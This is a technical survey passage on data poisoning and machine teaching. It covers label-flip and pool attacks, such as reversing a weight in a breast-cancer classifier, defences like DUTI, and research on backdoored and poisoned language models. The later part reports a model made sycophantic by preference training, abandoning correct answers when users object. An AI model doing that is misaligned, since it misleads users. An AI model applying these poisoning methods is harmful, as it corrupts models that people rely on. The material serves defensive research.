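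In one experiment, the victims learned to tell handwritten 8s from 9s using 500 images, to which the attacker added up to 125 poison points. The best substitutes were generally regularized about as strongly as the victim, because their gradients were then better aligned. Strongly regularized logistic and ridge models were an exception and transferred better to linear victims. If an attacker can find out only one thing about the learner, it should therefore probably be λ, which also determined whether a teaching set hit its target in the earlier examples.

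Some attacks built on a substitute did more damage than attacks built on the victim itself, so the full-knowledge search had not found the optimum. Demontis and colleagues explain that a smoother substitute can lead the search to a better local optimum.

Random forests, which combine many decision trees, held up well against the transferred poison. So did neural networks when the substitute was a strongly regularized linear model. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these victims have enough capacity to fit the odd-looking poison points without changing how they classify the rest. Among victims trained with the same algorithm, those with weaker regularization were easier to poison.

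These results are for attackers who only want more errors, not for those who aim at exact weights or a chosen topic.

### Teaching without knowing the learner

*Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) shows how much worse a teacher can do, in the worst case, when it knows neither the learner's algorithm nor the set of hypotheses the learner considers. The learner only has to agree with every example it has seen.

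A learner applies a threshold to one of three features, but the teacher doesn't know which one. There are six items: (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), which are positive, and the same three with all signs reversed, which are negative. If the learner uses the second feature, (2, 1, 3) and its mirror image are enough to teach it, because they lie closest to the correct threshold of zero. If the teacher leaves out (2, 1, 3), the other positive items have second features of 2 and 3, so a learner using that feature may put its threshold at 1.5 and get the missing item wrong. The same holds for every item, so the teacher has to show all six.

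With k features, the construction has 2k items. A teacher needs two of them if they know the feature and all 2k otherwise. The gap can thus be as large as the data set, even though each possible learner is about as simple as a learner can be.

Feedback closes most of the gap. In the interactive version, the learner hands over its current classifier after each round of examples, and the teacher tests it on every item. Items that the learner keeps getting wrong gain weight, and the teacher is more likely to show them next. If the best teaching set has t examples, there are N items and the learner considers H hypotheses, the expected number of examples is at most

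(1 + t log₂(2N)) × (ln H + ln(1/δ))

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For a threshold on a million items, with t = 2 and δ = 0.1, this comes to fewer than 700 examples. That is far more than two, but a teacher without feedback might need the whole million in the worst case.

In practice the method can do better. On 4,000 artificial points arranged in two moon shapes, it found 19 examples that trained a kernel SVM to within a percentage point of its accuracy on the full set. The SVM trained on all the data had 123 support vectors. On MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits, the method needed 4,445 examples.

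Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a teacher who knows nothing about the learner must either show or test every item, because the learner might be considering an exception at any item left out. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) also have the teacher query the learner, in a setting where the teacher's features differ from the learner's.

A poisoner can't simply adopt the interactive scheme, because it requires a victim that retrains after each batch and answers unlimited questions, and it assumes that no clean data interfere. The examples are also correctly labeled, since the teacher wants the learner to agree with them. The negative result comes from hypothesis sets built to be difficult, so it doesn't show that not knowing the learner is usually such a handicap. The difference between Gibbs sampling and variational inference is also far smaller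 than the difference between one unknown feature and another.

A 2025 survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, still listed transfer between models as a task for future research, because many attacks relied on knowing a specific model. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reported an attack on language models that works regardless of which model generated the poisoned data and which one trains on it. It builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text doesn't visibly express it. The attack survived 11 defences that filter or alter the training data, including one that had another model paraphrase every example.

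## Attacks that may only flip labels or pick from a fixed pool

In the topic-model attack, Mei and Zhu could treat word counts as continuous and round them at the end, because one word more or less hardly matters. A class label has only two values, so rounding can undo the whole change or double it. An attacker who can only add examples from a fixed collection has the same difficulty, since each example is either in the training set or out of it. The implicit gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, which neither attacker can make. Trying every combination is also impractical, because 100 labels allow about 10³⁰ combinations.

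Mei and Zhu study both attackers in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*. For label flips, they avoid the problem by leaving the learner's training out of the calculation.

### What a flip is worth

The earlier attacks measured risk by the distance between the learned model and the target. Here the risk is the target model's own total loss on the altered data. The idea is that a learner looks for a model with a low loss, so labels that suit the target should draw the learner toward it. Each flip then has a fixed value, whatever happens to the other labels:

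gain = ℓ(x·θ⋆, y) − ℓ(x·θ⋆, −y)

This is the drop in the target's loss when the label changes from y to −y. For the logistic loss, with m again the margin under the target,

gain = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − log(1 + eᵐ) = −m

because 1 + e⁻ᵐ equals e⁻ᵐ(1 + eᵐ). The gain is simply minus the label times the target's score. It is positive only for points that the target misclassifies, and largest for those it gets most badly wrong. With the hinge loss the gain has the same sign, but it is −2m for margins between −1 and 1 and 1 − m for lower ones.

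If flipping label i takes effort cᵢ and the attacker has a budget L, the attack is to

maximize the sum of the gains over the flipped labels, subject to their efforts adding up to at most L

Choosing which labels to flip is a knapsack problem, like packing the most valuable items under a weight limit. It is NP-hard, but an attacker can use a greedy rule and keep flipping the label with the largest gain per unit of effort. This rule works without retraining the learner and applies to non-convex losses.

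### Four labels

Suppose a logistic learner with one feature, no bias term and λ = 1 trains on four points, all labelled −1. It learns a weight of −0.60, and the attacker wants to reverse the sign. The effort values are arbitrary.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position x | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Target's score | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Gain from flipping | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Effort | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
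| Gain per unit of effort | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

With a budget of 4, the greedy rule flips B and then A, and the retrained weight is exactly the target, +0.60. With a budget of 7, it also flips C, and the weight overshoots to 0.96, so the larger budget gives the attacker a worse result.

Flipping C lowers the target's loss by 0.6 but lowers the loss of a weight of 0.96 by 0.96. The objective doesn't compare the target with its rivals, so it doesn't reflect that the learner would now choose one of them. Mei and Zhu concede in a footnote that their objective doesn't guarantee the target and is "merely an encouragement toward" it.

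The condition for an exact attack comes from the preference-data case, where Yang and colleagues showed that each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. In this example the shifts must add up to 5, and A contributes 3 and B contributes 2. The total gain is the inner product of the summed shifts with θ⋆, so maximizing it pushes the learner as far as possible in the target's direction. An exact attack instead has to move the learner the right distance and cancel any shifts perpendicular to θ⋆.

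After each flip, one of Yang and colleagues' search methods subtracts the resulting shift from the vector still required, then picks the flip whose shift points most nearly in the direction of what remains. They prove that the method finds the right flips if the shifts point in sufficiently different directions. On an artificial set of 200 shifts, this guarantee covered attacks of up to three flips, but the method still found most of the right flips in somewhat larger attacks.

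The directions of the shifts also limit how far any attacker can move the total. If no shift is longer than B and the cosine between any two is at most μ, then K flips can't produce a total shift longer than B√(K + μK(K − 1)). With B = 1, an attacker who needs a total shift of length 10 must flip at least 10 labels if all the shifts may be parallel, but at least 100 if they are all perpendicular.

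### How close the greedy rule comes

The greedy rule, as Mei and Zhu state it, can fall short of the 1 − 1/√e (about 39%) of the best possible gain that they say it guarantees. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with two items. Suppose one flip has a gain of 1 and an effort of 1, and another has a gain of 0.002 and an effort of 0.001. With a budget of 1, the greedy rule takes the second flip, which leaves too little budget for the first, and ends up with 0.2% of the best gain.

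The remedy is to compare the greedy choice with the best single item and keep the better one. In the four-point example with a budget of 3, greedy flips only B, for a gain of 1.2, while flipping A alone gives 1.8. The well-known proof of the 39% figure for this corrected rule had a gap. Tang and colleagues closed it and raised the figure to 40.5%. According to *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021), Feldman, Nutov and Shoham then showed that the worst case lies between 42.7% and 46.2%.

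These percentages apply to a broader class of problems, which includes the pool attack below. Label flips are easier because their gains add up. The greedily chosen flips and the first flip that doesn't fit together gain at least as much as the optimal set, so either the greedy set or that single flip achieves at least half the optimal gain. If every flip takes the same effort, the greedy rule is exactly optimal.

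### Reversing a weight in a cancer classifier

Mei and Zhu tested the attack on the Breast Cancer Wisconsin data, which contain 699 cases, each with nine numeric features and a benign or malignant label. They trained a logistic regression and an SVM. Both gave a positive weight to the feature "Normal Nucleoli", so higher values pointed to a benign case. The attacker wanted to reverse the sign of this weight and leave the others unchanged. This change could mislead a doctor who reads the weights to learn about the disease.

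Each flip took a random amount of effort between 1 and 10, and the budget was 700, enough for about 127 flips of average effort. For both learners, the weight moved toward its target much faster than when the attacker chose labels to flip at random, either from all labels or only from those with a positive gain. The other weights kept their signs and changed by at most 0.2.

Since no flip used more than 10 of the 700 units, the greedy rule must have achieved over 98% of the best possible gain. But the experiment doesn't show how many flips the attacker could have avoided by taking the learner's response into account, and random flipping is a weak baseline for that. Mei and Zhu knew of no earlier label-flip attacks, but *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) cites two on SVMs, from 2011 and 2012.

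### Choosing from a pool

Mei and Zhu's second attacker has a pool of ordinary-looking examples and may add some of them to the training set with a positive label. The learner is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The attacker has no target model and wants to change as many predictions as possible.

This problem is submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. A function f of a set is submodular if adding an item v to a small set S helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set T that contains S:

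f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) − f(T)

The proof for the nearest-neighbour attack starts from the fact that added positive examples can't change a prediction that is already positive. A negative prediction at x changes exactly when some added example is closer to x than the nearest negative example. Each added example z therefore flips the negative predictions in a fixed region R(z), and a set of examples flips those in the union of their regions. The attacker's objective is the share of future inputs that fall in this union. A new example contributes only the part of its region that the others don't already cover, and that part can only shrink as the set grows.

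Greedy selection can still miss the best set. Suppose there are six test inputs, and three candidates capture inputs 1–3, 4–6 and 2–5 respectively. An attacker who can add two examples can capture all six inputs by choosing the first two candidates. The greedy rule chooses the third candidate first, because it captures four inputs, and ends with five. When all candidates take equal effort, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the optimum, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee more for coverage problems unless P = NP.

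Mei and Zhu let the attacker add 40 examples, each requiring equal effort, in two tests where the learner had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s or good hotel reviews from bad ones. The 40 examples made up less than 1% of the digit images and about 2% of the reviews. Their plots show that the attack changed roughly 4% of the digit predictions and 14% of the review predictions, far more than random choices did. The 63% guarantee means that no other 40 examples from the same pool could have changed more than about 1.6 times as many predictions, a limit that an ordinary gradient search can't provide.

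All 40 chosen digits were 7s that the attacker labelled as 1s, and they were spread loosely over the range of 7s. Mislabelling an unusual 7 affects few inputs because few lie near it. A mislabelled 7 in a very dense region also affects few inputs, because correctly labelled 7s are already close to most of them.

Attacks on linear learners don't have diminishing returns in general. In the earlier example with 100 clean points and inputs no larger than 1, the first 99 poison points change no predictions, and two more reverse every prediction. A greedy attacker who counts changed predictions would see no benefit from adding any of the first 99.

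### The exact minimum for a known SVM

Unlike the two attacks above, Sabanayagam and colleagues' attack finds the fewest label changes that make an SVM change its prediction for one test point. They replace the SVM's training with its optimality conditions, as Mei and Zhu did for continuous data. These conditions contain products of labels and other unknowns, but because each label is either +1 or −1, a few linear inequalities can express each product exactly. A standard solver can then find the true optimum of the resulting mixed-integer linear program. The method also applies to very wide neural networks, which train like an SVM with a particular kernel.

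The method handles only a few hundred labels. On small data sets, the minimum number of flips can be very low. In one test on a social network of karate club members, flipping a single label cut the accuracy of a graph neural network by 50%.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found a case in which the exact answer is easy. If λ is at least as large as the sum of |K(xᵢ, xⱼ)| over all j, for every training point i, then no margin can exceed 1, whatever the labels. Every example then pushes with full strength, and the SVM's score for a test point t is

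(1/λ) Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, t)

Each training point contributes a term of fixed size to the sum that determines the prediction. To change the prediction with the fewest flips, the attacker flips the labels of the points that support it most, starting with the largest term, until the sum changes sign. This rule is also greedy, but it is exact because the formula describes what the learner will do.

The four points from the earlier example satisfy the condition when λ is at least 21. An SVM without a bias term then learns the weight (−3 − 2 − 1 + 1)/λ = −5/λ. Flipping A's label alone adds 6/λ, which makes the weight positive.

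On CIFAR-10, using image features from a separately trained network, this method could guarantee some correct predictions when the attacker flipped 1,000 labels, or 2% of the training set. An earlier method could guarantee none at 500 flips. That method trains many classifiers on separate parts of the data and lets them vote, so each flipped label affects only one vote. It assumes that a single flip can change any classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculated how many flips each classifier could actually withstand and found that splitting the data into more parts can make an ensemble weaker. In one CIFAR-10 test with strongly regularized kernel regression, the median guarantee was 219 flips with 10 classifiers and 173 with 1,000.

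### When the attacker knows only that the model is linear

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who doesn't know the learner's loss or training procedure. They define a data set's robustness for a given test point as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test point the class the attacker wants. For one handwritten 0, they found that changing two of more than a thousand labels was enough to allow such a classifier to classify it as a 4.

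Computing this number is NP-complete. The proof uses the vertex cover problem, which asks for the fewest nodes of a network that include at least one end of every link. Each node becomes a negative training example with its own feature. Each link becomes a positive example with the features of its two nodes and one extra feature that all links share. The test point has only the shared feature, and the attacker wants it classified as negative, so the weight on that feature must be negative. A link's example can then stay positive only if at least one of its nodes has a positive weight, which requires flipping that node's label. For a triangle, the attacker needs two flips.

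(This argument works only without a bias term. With a bias of −10, node weights of 5 and a shared weight of 3 meet all the requirements for the triangle without any flips. The problem is still hard, though, because finding the linear classifier with the fewest training errors is NP-hard in its own right.)

Gupta and colleagues therefore compute bounds. For the lower bound, they split the training set into small parts, find the exact minimum for each part with an integer program, and add up the results. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test point with the desired label and train a linear classifier on the enlarged set. If the classifier gives the test point the desired label, the attacker can flip the label of every training point that the classifier gets wrong, and the classifier then fits all the labels.

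The table shows averages over the test points for four of the 15 data sets. The last column shows how often a newly trained classifier gave the desired answer after the labels from the upper bound were flipped.

| Data set | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Desired answer after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 4s | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 | 17% |
| Film reviews (word counts) | 6,920 | 1 | 1,758 | 99% |
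| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Census incomes | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

The bounds are far apart. Even in the closest of the 15 cases, the upper bound was nearly four times the lower one.

The number can also understate or overstate what an attacker needs. For the digits, 11 changes made the desired answer possible, but the learner usually picked another classifier that fitted the labels about as well. For the film reviews, the number is too high. Probably no linear classifier fits the original labels perfectly, so the count includes errors that the model would make anyway and that a real learner tolerates. IP-RELABEL, an older tool that uses knowledge of the learner, proposed only 67 changes on average for the same reviews, and these worked 61% of the time.

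### Inputs made of categories

An attacker may also have to work with discrete features, such as the diagnosis codes in a health record. In *Manipulating Predictions over Discrete Inputs in Machine Teaching*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2024) use gradients only to shortlist which features to change. Their attacker knows the training data and the model's architecture, and wants the model to assign a chosen class to a given test case. The attack copies the k training examples most similar to the test case and uses the gradient to find the features that matter most. It tries changes to those features, keeps the best ones, adds the altered copies to the training set and retrains, repeating the process until the prediction changes.

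The attack needed less poison when the batch size, k, was small. On a malware data set, it added altered copies equal to 5.7% of the data when k was 100 and 16.3% when k was 400. On health records with k = 10, it needed 1.2%. Smaller batches mean more frequent retraining, which lets the attacker stop sooner and choose each batch based on the current model.

Wu and colleagues also used the method to correct a model's mistakes. On the malware data, correcting a group of wrong predictions took only 0.13%, though with much smaller batches. On another data set, where both tasks used batches of the same size, correcting mistakes took 6.5%, compared with 8.2% for causing them. The clean data probably help with corrections, since most of them already support the right answer. Each percentage is an upper limit on the true minimum.

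## Finding corrupted labels with a few trusted examples

The mathematics used to find an optimal attack can also help a defender find corrupted training data. As a defence, Mei and Zhu suggested in 2015 that human analysts check a list of the items an optimal attacker would change.

How useful such a list is depends on how well the defender guesses the attacker's goal. In the four-label example, the attacker flipped A and B to positive to teach a weight of +0.60. An optimal attack of this kind leaves labels that fit its target well. An analyst who suspects the right target would therefore check the best-fitting labels first, starting with A and B, while one who expects an attack towards −0.60 would check those two last.

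### Learners built for corrupted inputs

Robust learning prepares a model for test inputs that someone has altered by up to a given distance. Mei and Zhu argue that it is the wrong defence against training-set attacks because it assumes clean training data. If the training data is already poisoned, a robust learner guards against further changes to the poisoned data, which they expect to make the model "highly obtuse".

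They don't test this, but we can work through the earlier example with 100 clean points at x = 1. Suppose a robust logistic learner is designed for inputs that shift by up to 0.1, so it treats each training example as if it were at the worst position within that distance. The attacker adds points at x = 1 with the label −1. When the weight is positive, the learner treats the clean points as if they were at 0.9 and the poison points as if they were at 1.1. When the weight is negative, these positions are swapped.

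| Poison points | Weight, ordinary learner | Weight, robust learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0–81 | positive | positive |
| 82–99 | positive | zero |
| 100 | zero | zero |
| 101–122 | negative | zero |
| 123 or more | negative | negative |

A weight of zero gives every input even odds, so it is easier to make the robust learner useless but harder to reverse its predictions. Mei and Zhu's argument therefore holds if the attacker's goal is the first, but not if it is the second. Private learning limits the effect of altered training data, but neither private nor robust learning identifies which examples are wrong.

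### The smallest correction

Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, start from a few examples whose labels an expert has verified. Their method, DUTI, also needs the training set and the learning algorithm. There are too few trusted items to train a good model on, so the defender uses them to correct the existing labels Y:

minimize the distance between Y′ and Y, subject to the model trained on Y′ predicting both the trusted labels and Y′ itself

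The trusted items replace the attacker's target model, and the distance between Y and Y′ replaces the attacker's effort. The labels that differ between Y and Y′ are suspected of being corrupted. Requiring the model to predict Y′ as well makes the new labels self-consistent.

The threshold classifiers on the integers 1 to 10 show how one trusted item can expose several errors. Suppose the correct threshold is 5, but someone has changed the labels of 5, 6 and 7 to negative. The data now fit a threshold of 8 perfectly, so nothing looks wrong. Then an expert verifies that 5 is positive. Every threshold classifier that labels 5 positive also labels 6 and 7 positive, so the smallest self-consistent correction changes all three labels.

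Without self-consistency, a learner that minimizes training errors would need only two corrections. After the labels on 5 and 6 are corrected, a threshold of 5 makes one error and every other threshold makes at least two. The model would be right, but the wrong label on 7 would go undetected.

How many errors a trusted item exposes depends on its position. Verifying 7 would expose only the error in its own label, and verifying 9 would expose none. To catch every self-consistent corruption, the defender needs both 4 and 5, which are the teaching set for this threshold. For any finite collection of classifiers, the trusted items must likewise include a teaching set, because otherwise another classifier that agrees with all of them could have produced the labels. The teaching dimension is therefore also the smallest number of items the expert must verify. For the all-positive classifier in Goldman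 and Kearns's hard collection, the expert must verify all ten items. Zhang and colleagues give no such guarantee for DUTI and leave the theory to future work.

### Solving it with fractional labels

Trying every relabelling of a real data set is impossible, so DUTI replaces the strict conditions with penalties. For regression with n training items and m trusted items, it solves

minimize (1/m) Σⱼ cⱼ ℓ(x̃ⱼ, ỹⱼ, θ) + (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ + δᵢ, θ) + (γ/n) Σᵢ |δᵢ| over δ, subject to θ = A(X, Y + δ)

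The first term is the retrained model's loss on the trusted items (x̃ⱼ, ỹⱼ), where cⱼ is the expert's confidence in each. The second measures self-consistency. The third penalises the label changes δᵢ with weight γ. Because it uses absolute values, it favours a few large corrections over many small ones, as in the lake attack.

In classification, DUTI can split an item's label among the classes. An image labelled 7 might become 60% a 1 and 40% a 7, and the learner then trains on both labels with those weights. The distance from the old label is the share moved to other classes, here 0.6.

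This is a bilevel problem like the attacker's, and Zhang and colleagues solve it the same way, by replacing training with its optimality condition and using the implicit gradient to adjust the labels. The learner's objective must be smooth and strongly convex. For kernel ridge regression, the trained model has an exact formula, which turns the search into a lasso problem with a unique solution. Classifiers have no such formula, so the search may miss the best correction.

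To rank the suspects, DUTI starts with a γ so high that hardly any labels change, then repeatedly halves it and solves the problem again from the previous solution. Each reduction lowers the penalty on label changes and usually adds suspects. In classification, an item becomes a suspect once its old label no longer has the largest share. The process stops when the list exceeds the number of items that the expert has agreed to check. Items that appeared earlier rank higher, and among items that appeared at the same time, those with larger changes rank higher. DUTI also proposes a label for each suspect.

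### Experiments with known errors

Zhang and colleagues knew of no public data set with a record of its labelling errors, so they created their own:

| Data | Training items | Wrong labels | Trusted items | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 340 | 96 | 40 | Disagreement with a classifier trained on applicants over 25 |
| Census incomes | 1,000 | 218 | 40 | Disagreement with a classifier trained on men |
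| Handwritten digits | 400 | 133 | 160 | A network's mistakes on blurred copies |
| Noisy sine curve | 100 | 24 | 3 | One peak turned upside down |

The learners were kernel ridge regression for the curve and kernel logistic regression for the rest. One rival method, from Koh and Liang, ranked labels by influence, the effect of a small label change on the trusted items' loss. A second flagged training items that disagreed with the nearest trusted item. A third, from Bhadra and Hein, looked for labels that clashed with those of similar items. It works only with two classes, and Zhang and colleagues gave it an advantage by supplying the number of wrong labels in each class.

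DUTI clearly did best on the loan and income data. On the digits, the influence method was almost as good at finding wrong labels, but DUTI was better at proposing the right ones. Fewer than 200 suggestions were enough to correct more than half of the 133 errors.

The difference is clearest on the sine curve, where all three trusted points lay near one side of the inverted peak. DUTI's 25 top-ranked points covered the whole peak, while the influence and nearest-item methods flagged only points close to the trusted ones and missed half the errors. Influence describes the effect of small changes to the uncorrected data, whereas DUTI retrains as it changes the labels. Zhang and colleagues also credit the self-consistency term, which smoothed the proposed labels to nearly match the original curve.

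These tests favour DUTI in some ways. In the loan and income data, the classifier that defined the errors also labelled the trusted items, and some of the "errors" were probably its own mistakes. The digit test used 160 trusted images to check only 400 training images, and did not show how well a model trained on the trusted images alone would do. No attacker chose the errors in any of these tests, so the stealthy regression attacks of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, which DUTI mostly withstood, were a harder test in that respect.

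### When trusted items mislead or miss

A model can get a trusted item wrong even when every training label is right. It may be too simple for the true boundary, have little training data near the trusted item, or have fitted noise. DUTI will then flag correct labels as errors. If an expert finds no real errors among the flagged labels, Zhang and colleagues advise looking for one of these causes.

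Trusted items can also be correct but useless. In an invented example, the Ministry of Magic from the Harry Potter books has turned down well-educated graduates who lack magical ancestors. Two verified decisions about graduates of pure magical descent, one well educated and one not, would not expose this bias. An attacker who knows the trusted items can exploit such gaps by requiring the poisoned model to get them all right.

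An attacker can also exploit DUTI's preference for few changes. After the pivot attack on the five-year lake record, the fitted line is flat at 100 days, while the correct line gives 96 for the last year. If the defender trusts the 96 and we ignore self-consistency, the smallest total correction lowers only the last count, by 6.7 days. The attacker had raised that count by only 4 days and had also changed three others. The corrected slope would be −1.3 instead of −2. Zhu and colleagues suggest treating attack and defence as a repeated game, in which the learner plans for the attacker's next move.

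DUTI is also slow because every step of the search retrains the learner. Zhang and colleagues' implementation could handle a few thousand training items. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) also used a small trusted subset, but to make deep networks more robust to wrong labels rather than to list suspect labels for an expert.

### Tracing poison in language models

For large models, researchers have mostly given up on solving the bilevel problem exactly and look for signs that take less computation to find that a training example caused a given behaviour. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted harmful or backdoor examples in the fine-tuning data of three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then tried to trace the trained models' bad answers back to those examples.

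The RepT method compares each training example with the bad answer by how the model represents the prompt just before answering and how its internal state would have to change to begin the answer. The table shows the share of the highest-ranked examples that were planted, for Llama-2-7B. LESS is an earlier gradient-based method.

| Method | Harmful data, top 10 | Harmful data, top 250 | Backdoor, top 10 | Backdoor, top 250 |
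|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.1% | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| LESS | 90% | 24% | 12% | 7% |
| RepT | 99.6% | 99% | 100% | 99.8% |

However, the defender needs a bad answer to start from. To find one caused by a backdoor, the defender usually has to know the trigger already, much as DUTI needs a trusted item near the corrupted labels.

Finding planted examples also doesn't show how much each one matters. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, measured this by retraining. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a range of other questions were harmful. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores lowered this to about 40%, while removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% made hardly any difference.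 The scores therefore helped identify which examples did more harm, but removing the highest-scoring ones repaired little of the damage. Training on a random 5% of the advice, about 295 examples, made the model as harmful as training on the full set, so a defender may have to find nearly all the bad examples.

Correcting labels can work better than deleting examples. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a model that had learned from its preference data to comply with dangerous requests when they came with harmless formatting instructions. They flagged preference pairs in which the difference between the two responses resembled the change in the model's internal state. Removing the top-ranked pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78%.

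Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to another fault in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, and it failed. Preference training had made the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32%, although no preference pair showed this behaviour. Removing up to 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs did not lower the rate. In about half the pairs, one model had written all the preferred responses and a much less compliant model all the rejected ones, so many pairs probably each contributed a little to the effect. When the researchers trained on pairs of this kind with the two models' roles reversed, the rate fell to 0.6%.

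That fault was accidental, but an attacker can make poison that is just as hard to filter. Draganov and colleagues report that their attack still works when the defender knows exactly how the poison entered the data. They recommend examining the trained model as well as its training set.

A defender who knows every poisoned example may still have to retrain the model to remove their effects. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave every poisoned example to eight methods designed to make a trained model forget chosen data. None undid all the attacks, which included backdoors and attempts to lower overall accuracy.

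Retraining can also fail when the list of manipulated examples is incomplete. In experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data. Retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove the harm, so the remaining manipulated examples, 0.2% of the training data, were enough to sustain it. But one forgetting method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed a backdoor when the defender had identified only a tenth of the manipulated examples.
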